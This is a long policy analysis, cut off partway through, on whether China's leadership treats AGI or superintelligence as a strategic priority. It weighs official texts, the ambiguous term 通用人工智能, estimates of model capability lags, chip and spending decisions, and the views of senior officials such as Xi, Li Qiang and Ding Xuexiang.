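# How China's leadership might respond if superintelligence became a strategic priority

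## The question and the background it needs

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, some leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to outperform people at most kinds of thinking within years rather than decades. Chinese companies build the closest rivals to the American models. The leaders of the one party that governs China have given little public sign that they share the American developers' expectation.

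If China's leaders came to share this view and put superintelligence at the centre of national strategy, they could try to build it, restrict its development at home, obstruct the Americans or bargain with them. They could also do several of these at once. Nobody has seen this happen, so any account of their response is partly a forecast.

### Why Americans need an answer

Most American proposals about advanced AI depend on a guess about what Beijing will do. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes the reasoning of David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, that the American lead is only six to nine months, so "every month counts". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, favours slowing down, but only by as much as the lead allows, because he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if the US slows any further. In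 *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

The guess in both cases is that Chinese developers would continue at about the same speed whatever the United States did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American releases that an American slowdown would slow them too. That seems true of how the laboratories work now, but it may not hold if China's leadership had just changed its mind about superintelligence. The leadership could then treat an American pause as a chance to catch up by spending more, or as an opening for talks.

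Deterrence and diplomacy both require knowing how China's leaders would respond, and that information is missing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing human-level AI. It also recommends that they prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Threatening to intervene might stop a Chinese programme, but it might also persuade Beijing to start one or hide it. CNAS wants diplomatic channels as well, and prospects for those improved after Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up further talks. Each side's potential gains from such talks depend on what the other fears.

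### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, which matters when someone claims that China is pursuing AGI. CNAS defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. ChinaTalk's definition requires AI to surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain, which comes close to superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, describes a system that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and explains its appeal by noting that wages make up half of world output.

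Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks most company talk about AGI is fundraising. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he defines AGI as an agent that learns to grow step by step. His example is Tong Tong, a simulated child who began with toys on a desktop and now does household chores. Alibaba is pursuing AGI by Wu's definition, but probably not by Zhu's. Geopolitechs adds that people within a single Chinese company often don't share a definition, so an executive's statement may be only a personal view.

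A government can value Wu's kind of AGI as it values any other labour-saving technology. Superintelligence changes the political stakes because it might also give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for the holder to impose its will on all rivals. Whether AI would give anyone such a lead is disputed. CNAS argues that even AGI would not bring dominance by itself, since a state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. A leader could therefore believe that superintelligence is coming and still not build a strategy around it.

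Compute, the third term, means the chips and running time that developers need to train and operate AI models. It is the resource Chinese developers most conspicuously lack.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Most claims about Beijing's AGI ambitions rest on the Chinese expression 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the expression can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

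In late April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's senior decision-making body, told officials that "importance should be attached" to developing 通用人工智能, to building an innovation ecosystem for it and to preventing risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* points out that this was the first Politburo readout to promote the technology, and that translators render the term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence" depending on context. The statement could mean that the leadership had endorsed the pursuit of human-level AI, or that it had noticed ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, and wanted Chinese equivalents.

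Party media usually follow a large announcement with explanations, and here the explanation favours the modest reading. According to ChinaTalk, a couple of months after the meeting an op-ed in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred back to the Politburo's sentence and contrasted "specialised" AI, built for one job, with "general-purpose" AI, which can do many. The op-ed did not suggest that general-purpose AI would outthink people, and it put the technology at an early stage. *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), a *South China Morning Post* report carried in The Star, describes a *People's Daily* commentary from June of that year, possibly the same article. The reporters translated the term as "artificial general intelligence", but the uses the newspaper listed were fairly ordinary ones, namely office work, biopharmaceuticals,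 remote sensing and weather forecasting.

There is also a serious case that the Chinese term means the same thing as AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. Heide also quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* that goes further than "many tasks", describing a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

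Hannas and Chang show convincingly that the term can mean AGI and often does. That doesn't establish what the Politburo meant by it in one sentence in April 2023. A gloss in the Party's own newspaper is closer evidence of that, even at second hand. It is safest to judge the term by the surrounding text and ignore the translator's choice. Nearby mentions of human-level or "strong" AI suggest that it means AGI, while a list of hospital and traffic applications suggests that it doesn't.

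### The party-state in outline

The Chinese Communist Party decides policy and the government carries it out, a system scholars call the party-state. Xi Jinping leads it as the Party's general secretary and is also state president. The Politburo, which ranks below him, had 24 members at the time of the 2023 meeting and, as Heide describes it, brings together key officials from the Party, the state and the military. Its seven-member Standing Committee settles the largest questions. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, is the cabinet, which runs the ministries and issues national plans, including the 2017 AI plan. Because ministries compete and overlap, the Party also has central commissions, each chaired by a senior leader, to coordinate them on one field of policy. In early 2025, ChinaTalk named Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as head of the science and technology commission. The armed forces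 belong to the Party rather than to the government, and Xi commands them as chairman of its Central Military Commission. Outsiders see little of the deliberation in any of these bodies. They mostly see which topics are chosen and the summaries, called readouts, that state media publish afterwards. The Politburo occasionally holds study sessions led by an outside expert, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* treats as a signal of what the leadership considers important.

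### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months since the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. Estimates for 2026 range from about four months to about nine, and much of the variation arises because researchers measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October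 2025. The lag of open-weight models is a fair proxy for the lag of Chinese models, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had the highest open-weight score in Epoch's table, 151.6, and scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. But Kimi's margin of error overlaps with that of GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put those models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert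 about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from either result.

Newer cyber results do not show the gap narrowing further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index to place the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

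The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may be the better guide to general ability, because it runs some tests of its own that developers cannot have trained on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the June 2026 model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months. CAISI found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five domains. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch's comparison by country found an average lag of about seven months.

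Benchmark scores can suggest a much closer contest, but they don't measure how far behind a model is in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Score gaps also shrink on tests where most good models get close to full marks. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, but on CAISI's private programming test they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* likewise suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

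By late November 2026 the press was reporting a wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It suggests the lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rental and developers guard against distillation (training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities). Nine months is a projection, and a recent change to Artificial Analysis's method slightly disadvantaged Chinese models. Six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for released models in general use. The gap between the models that laboratories have internally is probably larger. ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release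 theirs quickly.

This lag also depends on Chinese developers being able to learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without them, Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months. The estimate is rough and starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much of a lead the US advantage in compute should provide. If Beijing decided that it had to reach superintelligence first, its developers would have less and less to learn from American work as they caught up.

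### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that China "is racing to AGI" may mean any of three things, and evidence for the weakest claim is often used to support the strongest.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is a national priority in China. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, the first on AI since 2018, Xi stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*. But ChinaTalk judged AI to be one of several technologies that the leadership pushes.

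AGI is a stated goal of some Chinese companies. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Whether it is a goal of the state depends on what officials mean by the term, which is ambiguous, and on how they have acted on it. ChinaTalk describes a funding round in which the industry ministry listed AGI beside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, when American firms were building clusters of 100,000. CNAS concluded in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

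*Superintelligence is expected soon and governs strategy.* For this to be true, China's leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is near, believe that it would bring great power, and be willing to put other goals second. No public evidence shows that they meet all three conditions. ChinaTalk found no clear sign in early 2025 that senior policymakers believed even AGI was near, and Helen Toner, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the readout of that April's study session. The shift in priority assumed in this report's question would occur when the claim became true.

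The Bank of China's AI programme, announced in January 2025, is good evidence that AI is a priority, but it does little to support stronger claims, such as that China is betting on AGI. Its size, one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, could suggest such a bet, and the bank's chairman did call large models a pillar of national security. But the money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and air taxis.

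### What can count as evidence

Official texts are the most direct source on what leaders want their subordinates to do, but they are also written to persuade. When Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" over AI, he may have been stating policy or reassuring foreigners, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. Silence is even harder to interpret. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese officials say so little about AGI that Americans resort to guessing, sometimes going as far as to suggest a hidden Manhattan Project.

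Actions are harder to fake than statements. Budgets, chip allocations and licensing delays show what officials will give up for a goal, but the same action often fits several motives. For example, ChinaTalk points out that ordinary economic or military concerns could justify the $47 billion third round of China's state chip fund just as well as a sprint to AGI could.

Precedents, especially the Mao-era nuclear and satellite programmes that Xi likes to invoke, show what the party-state has achieved once its leaders committed to a goal. They are much weaker evidence of whether, or when, its leaders will commit to pursuing superintelligence.

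Researchers can study an event that has not happened only through models and scenarios. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent, then applies what it calls "informed speculation". This approach can show that a plan would fail even under its own assumptions, but not how likely the assumed world is. The signs to watch for in the real world are fairly concrete. ChinaTalk names a government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their public tone, and as of early 2025 it had seen no whole-nation effort of that kind.

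## What China's leaders now say and do about AGI

Since 2023, China's leadership has published four texts that both sides cite in the debate over whether it is pursuing AGI: a Politburo statement, the readout of a speech by Xi, a State Council plan and a Five-Year Plan. If the Party's leaders made superintelligence central to their strategy, the change would appear as a departure from these texts or from the government's spending and chip policy over the same period.

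### Four official texts

In April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to 通用人工智能. The instruction appeared in the summary of a quarterly meeting on economic and social development, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, and it set no target or date. Heide still saw it as a change, because the 2017 AI plan and the documents after it had rarely mentioned general systems.

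Xi set out his views at greater length at the Politburo study session of April 2025. His main message, in CSET's translation, was to "persist in being self-reliant" and "be strongly oriented toward applications". He invoked the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), the Party's name for concentrating the state, companies and scientists on a chosen technology, but he asked for that concentration on high-end chips and basic software, and he wanted companies to lead the work of turning AI into industry. AEI, an American think tank, takes the session as evidence that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. That fairly describes Xi's emphasis, although he also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, which a government interested only in applications could leave to others.

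One line of the speech sounds stronger in English than in Chinese. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes Xi as urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and CSET's translation has "win superiority". The Chinese readout, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, has 占领先机、赢得优势, which means roughly "get in early and gain an advantage". Nothing in it corresponds to "decisive". In the full sentence, Xi says roughly that China must achieve breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to gain an advantage in AI. Shortly before, he had admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He was describing how to catch up in AI and said nothing about a decisive strategic advantage.

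The State Council's AI Plus plan followed in August 2025. Johnson quotes its promise of a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and lists its goals, including foundation models for science, "AI-native enterprises" and AI agents in public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan is ambitious, but most of its goals concern how widely people use AI. At least one big city has set similar goals. The headline targets in Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), a plan for the years to 2030, include core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) and an uptake of over 90% for AI devices and agents.

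The government mentioned AGI again in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan it submitted to the national legislature. An English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), translates the aim as to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes the Chinese: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. This phrase follows a list of technologies that officials should encourage: multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, "embodied" AI such as robots, and swarm intelligence.

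Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term can no longer mean general-purpose AI here, because the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型). This is a good argument, since drafters who meant only versatile models would have had little reason to mention them twice under different names.

The plan's mention of AGI shows that the term has entered official use more than it shows a commitment to building it. Officials are to encourage agents, promote large models and explore AGI, and exploring is the least demanding of the three. The national drafters may have borrowed the wording, since the Beijing city government used nearly the same phrase, 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to AGI"), in measures it published in May 2023. Qian notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. It is also absent from the titles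 of the chapters on future industries, core technologies and compute in the contents list of the Chinese text, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*. The LessWrong post counts less than half a sentence on AGI in a 140-page document and suggests that the drafters may not understand what the term means. They may also have understood it and thought AGI was distant.

### The case that AGI is already central

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that AGI moved in stages from a long-term research goal to national policy, and that local governments did much of the early work. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the founding of Song-Chun Zhu's institute. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool compute from several clouds, fund research on large models and build tests for AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan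 for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams, with subsidies for winning projects that settled there. In April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI research into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

These local initiatives are Johnson's best evidence, because governments are spending public money on them under the name of AGI. How they use the money is less clear. ChinaTalk staged the question as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. When the Believer brings up the local initiatives, the Skeptic replies that the fine print is about healthcare, government services, urban management and self-driving cars. Johnson's account of the Beijing measures has a similar list.

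His inference from the provinces to the central government is weaker. None of the passages he quotes from the AI Plus plan contains 通用人工智能 (AGI), and he describes what the plan covers as "AGI-linked" or "AGI-adjacent". He also relies on a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry, but the ministry referred there to 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which the Five-Year Plan later mentioned separately from AGI. He also cites the head of Alibaba calling AGI a certainty as a sign of what the party-state thinks, but this shows only what a company executive was willing to say.

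Johnson replies that diffusion and frontier research are "mutually reinforcing", so a plan to put agents in every factory also advances AGI. It may, since deployment brings in revenue and data. But if every policy for using AI counts as pursuit of AGI, no Chinese AI policy could count against his claim.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET paper by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), documents a group of senior Chinese scientists who think it unwise to rely on large models alone to reach AGI, and finds the same doubts in government planning. In CSET's view, China is pursuing practical AI and AGI at the same time, and is pursuing AGI by several routes, including large models, brain-inspired AI, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI.

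Embodied AI matters most for the dispute because the state plainly supports it. Qian describes it as a loop in which a model perceives its surroundings, predicts what an action would do, acts through a robot and then trains on the result. Its advocates expect the physical world to supply training data that text and simulation can't. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that China is embracing the approach both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* presents Wuhan as a place where researchers expose AI to real-world problems, with the eventual aim of building general AI. Planners there expected the city's computing networks to reach a combined 30 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

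If these scientists are right about how AGI will arrive, an analyst who looks only for giant clusters training language models will underestimate China's effort. But a country with a large manufacturing base and a shrinking workforce would subsidise robots whether or not it was pursuing AGI, and Qian thinks those economic reasons are probably what the state has in mind. She also describes the clearest channel by which the scientists' view reached the leadership, a lecture to the Politburo in April 2025 by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zheng holds that AGI must be able to sense and deal with its physical and social surroundings as well as handle data. The readout doesn't mention AGI, though, so either Zheng didn't discuss it or the leaders chose not to publicise what he told them.

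### The case that it is not

Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington think tank, states the opposite view most bluntly. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to exploit AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). This is slightly overstated, since the Five-Year Plan, which came out a month earlier, does include a line on AGI. But as a description of priorities, it has plenty of support. American Affairs likewise finds that perhaps the most influential Chinese view, in both policy and practice, treats AI as something like electricity.

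In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan writes that Chinese developers compete instead on efficiency, on adoption, and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots. For efficiency, they do things like storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. For adoption, they give models away so that others build on them. Chan attributes this partly to Beijing's policies and partly to the shortage of chips and money. The shortage makes these choices weaker evidence about the developers' goals, because a laboratory that cared only about AGI would also work on efficiency if it couldn't buy enough chips.

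According to an essay in The Wire China, most of the leadership's influential advisers remain unconvinced that AGI is imminent, and regard the current kind of AI as a promising step that is probably not enough to reach it. The essay adds that the top leaders have not yet made AGI a national priority or target. The Five-Year Plan has not really changed that, because its sentence on AGI sets no date or measure of success.

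The Wire China and the CSET researchers both rely on much the same fact, that senior Chinese experts doubt larger language models will lead to AGI. The Wire China infers that China isn't racing, and CSET infers that it is pursuing AGI by other routes. Both can be right, because someone who believes that AGI needs robots, new theory and another decade or two has a reason to fund research now but no reason to reorganise the economy around AGI. The disagreement is then largely about how urgently China is pursuing AGI, and what its leaders do is better evidence of that than the terms they use.

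### Money, chips and permits

China spends far less on AI than the United States. ChinaTalk calculated in early 2025 that the Bank of China's AI programme came to about $28 billion a year, while OpenAI and its partners intended to spend $100 billion a year on Stargate, their data-centre project. Alibaba, which had announced the largest AI infrastructure investment by a private Chinese company, planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. By early 2026, according to Brookings, the four biggest American spenders had announced a combined $650 billion for the year.

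These figures are weaker evidence of Beijing's beliefs than they seem. The American money is private, so it reflects investors' beliefs rather than the White House's. Chinese companies have less to spend and can't freely buy the best chips. How the government uses the resources it controls is better evidence. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier state "megaproject" for AI spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects.

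China's handling of its chips supports the same conclusion. ChinaTalk's Believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if export controls allowed. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million AI chips or more in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but that they ended up in small and often underused data centres, and no official or investor stepped in to gather them. This was the situation in early 2025 and may have changed. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* says the new plan reasserts central authority over where data centres are built. The stated reason is that local governments wasted resources by building them without regard to demand or electricity supply. That authority would also be useful if the leadership later wanted to concentrate compute on one project.

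Beijing's most telling choice was to limit imports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, after Washington relaxed its controls on selling it to China. Brookings reports that Beijing did this to favour Chinese chipmakers. If China's leaders expected superintelligence within two or three years, they would probably have taken every chip they could get. But they might well have limited imports if they expected it in fifteen years and didn't trust the United States to keep selling. The decision is therefore good evidence that they don't see AGI as urgent, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to it.

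China's handling of chatbot licenses and open-weight models also suggests that its leaders are not in a hurry. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes the delay as a sign that the government is willing to slow AI down to keep control. Chinese laboratories also keep releasing strong open-weight models, which their American rivals can use. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, found that laboratory leaders had felt no government pressure to stop, even as press reports suggested that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. If the government thought these models were decisive for national power, it would be unlikely to let companies give them away for long. Restrictions would be a more meaningful change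 than another mention of AGI in a plan, though they could also have commercial motives.

Some state-backed work does fit the argument that AGI is central. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed it had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian points out that American developers would call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, and that many of them expect it to lead to AGI. But the institute presented the system in terms of the state's adoption targets.

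Qian concludes that outsiders who search Chinese documents for American terms will miss important work. That seems right, and it weakens the sceptical case. But it doesn't follow that China's leaders are driving that work. Qian also describes state-backed laboratories interpreting AI Plus creatively to justify research they already wanted to do. When scientists describe AGI research as industrial upgrading to get funding, the officials who fund it may think they are paying for industrial upgrading.

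### Four lenses and a mixed answer

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS uses four "lenses" to interpret whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that China's approach may be best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. ChinaTalk had reached a similar view a year earlier. It argued that asking whether "China" is racing assumes a single actor, when some founders dream of AGI, policymakers want practical results and investors waver.

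Much of the evidence conflicts because it describes different actors. Several state-backed institutes and company founders explicitly pursue AGI. Some cities and provinces fund it, often from the same budgets as hospital software and traffic management. The central government mostly asks for wider use of AI and for Chinese chips. The evidence is therefore mixed for the country as a whole, but more one-sided for the top leadership, which has allowed and sometimes encouraged AGI research without visibly giving up anything else for it.

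If Xi changed his mind, he could draw on existing local programmes and institutes with AGI in their names, and officials could cite a sentence in the Five-Year Plan as authority for doing much more.

### The reply on "super intelligence"

In September 2026 Beijing briefly appeared to accept the word "superintelligence". Trump had been trying to rename artificial intelligence throughout the US government. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that American officials said "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" when briefing the press on Xi's state visit. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it the next day, 26 September, a spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what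 term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

This shows very little about what Chinese leaders believe. The Americans were using "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, including today's chatbots, so accepting the name did not mean accepting that superintelligence in the usual sense is coming. The spokesperson also did not adopt the term for China's own use. The reply carried no risk for China, while quarrelling with Trump over a word just after a state visit might have done some harm. A competent spokesperson would have given much the same answer whether Xi expected superintelligence in three years or thought the idea absurd.

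The Foreign Ministry had given a fuller reply twelve days earlier. Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down because he feared losing control of the technology, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed with him. Asked about this, the ministry's Guo Jiakun said that spreading narratives about threats, along with confrontation and unfair competition, could only hinder the global governance of AI. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Распространение нарративов об угрозах со стороны искусственного интеллекта не отвечает интересам* (2026), he asked all sides to promote open and inclusive development instead. The report does not quote him on whether AI might escape human control, and he treated the American executives' fear mainly as an obstacle to cooperation.

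Chinese statements since then have kept to that line, with one change of tone. On 23 October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that China and the United States should ensure that AI "remains under human control" and should discuss rules that apply worldwide. In Xinhua's report of the remarks, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he calls the technology artificial intelligence, four weeks after the exchange over terms. People worried about superintelligence also talk about human control, but a government worried about chatbots or autonomous weapons could use the same phrase.

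In November Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called AI a common asset of humanity and warned against closed blocs, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. Xi spoke at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls again. He called for deeper cooperation in "the digital economy and artificial intelligence" and for turning innovation into growth, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. This economic framing is expected in a speech to trading partners, but he also used it with the Politburo in 2025.

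Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, has gone further than any of these officials. In February 2025 he wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong", and ChinaTalk's Believer cites the article as rhetoric fit for an AGI race. He told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear is no reason to restrict AI in general, according to a second-hand report by the Russian outlet sia.ru, *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He would limit only systems that can exceed their design or change their own goals. Gao sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy but doesn't speak for the leadership. Still, his position shows that a senior Chinese adviser can take strong AI seriously, admit that some systems might become uncontrollable, and see no case for slowing down.

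## The people and institutions that shape AI strategy

Only Xi Jinping could make superintelligence a national priority, but the people who would advise him and carry out the work already disagree about what AI is for. Their current powers and interests are fairly well documented. Predictions of what each would recommend after a shift in priority are inferences from those interests, and they are weak for the army and the security services.

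### Xi and the Standing Committee

At his first meeting with ministers in 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making" transformation and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). He asked for a whole-nation effort to clear technical bottlenecks but warned provincial governments against reckless spending. In July he gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Kristy Loke, who contributed to Asia Society's account of the conference, considers the speech his clearest statement yet of China's aims for AI, which are to lead in it and share its benefits through a strategy of openness. A secret, rapid push for superintelligence would fit Xi's demand for self-reliance but break the promise of openness he has made to other countries.

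Xi seems to worry about disobedience inside the Party at least as much as about any technology. In October 2026 the Central Committee, the Party's larger leadership body, met to discuss discipline and confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military leaders, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). Only 279 of the 376 people elected to it in 2022 attended. In NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to* (2026), the China scholar Neil Thomas calculates that this was the lowest attendance rate since Mao's time. Officials who have watched these purges have good reason to applaud a new priority rather than voice doubts about it. Xi could therefore change policy quickly, but he might learn late, or never, that the new policy was failing. He also still complains that subordinates ignore or misapply some of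 his directives.

Premier Li Qiang talks more about workers. At the World Internet Conference on 3 November, he said that AI should extend human abilities without replacing people altogether, and warned that algorithms built only for efficiency could trap ordinary workers. 聯合新聞網's *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026) also reports that he asked countries to keep technology from getting out of control, and that he said networks of models and agents were starting to learn, decide and evolve on their own. Li would have to manage the unemployment that advanced AI might cause, so he would probably argue for a slower rollout at home even if he supported the research.

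These people may not hold their posts for long, because the next Party congress will choose a new leadership in the second half of 2027. Most observers expect Xi, who is 73 and has no visible successor, to stay on.

### The science commission and the ministries

Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Standing Committee with Xi and Li, would be the obvious person to put in charge. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026) identifies him as director of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, and reports a January speech in which he called for stronger basic research and a leading role for companies. In April he told a conference in Fuzhou that AI must remain under human control however far the technology advances, according to Kurir's *Ding Sjuesijang prisustvovao otvaranju 9. samita o izgradnji Digitalne Kine*. That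 was the last of his five points, after self-reliance, practical use, a healthy industry and openness. Ding would probably recommend an organised effort to build superintelligence, with safety as a condition.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), headed by Zheng Shanjie as of November, writes the Five-Year Plans and steers large investments. Its main AI project so far is a network for moving computing work inland. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how the NDRC laid out eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters from 2022, so that companies on the crowded coast could use cheap electricity in the west. Its planners have spent years dealing with idle data centres and fear waste. If superintelligence became a priority, they would probably propose more power stations and larger clusters, with Beijing choosing the sites.

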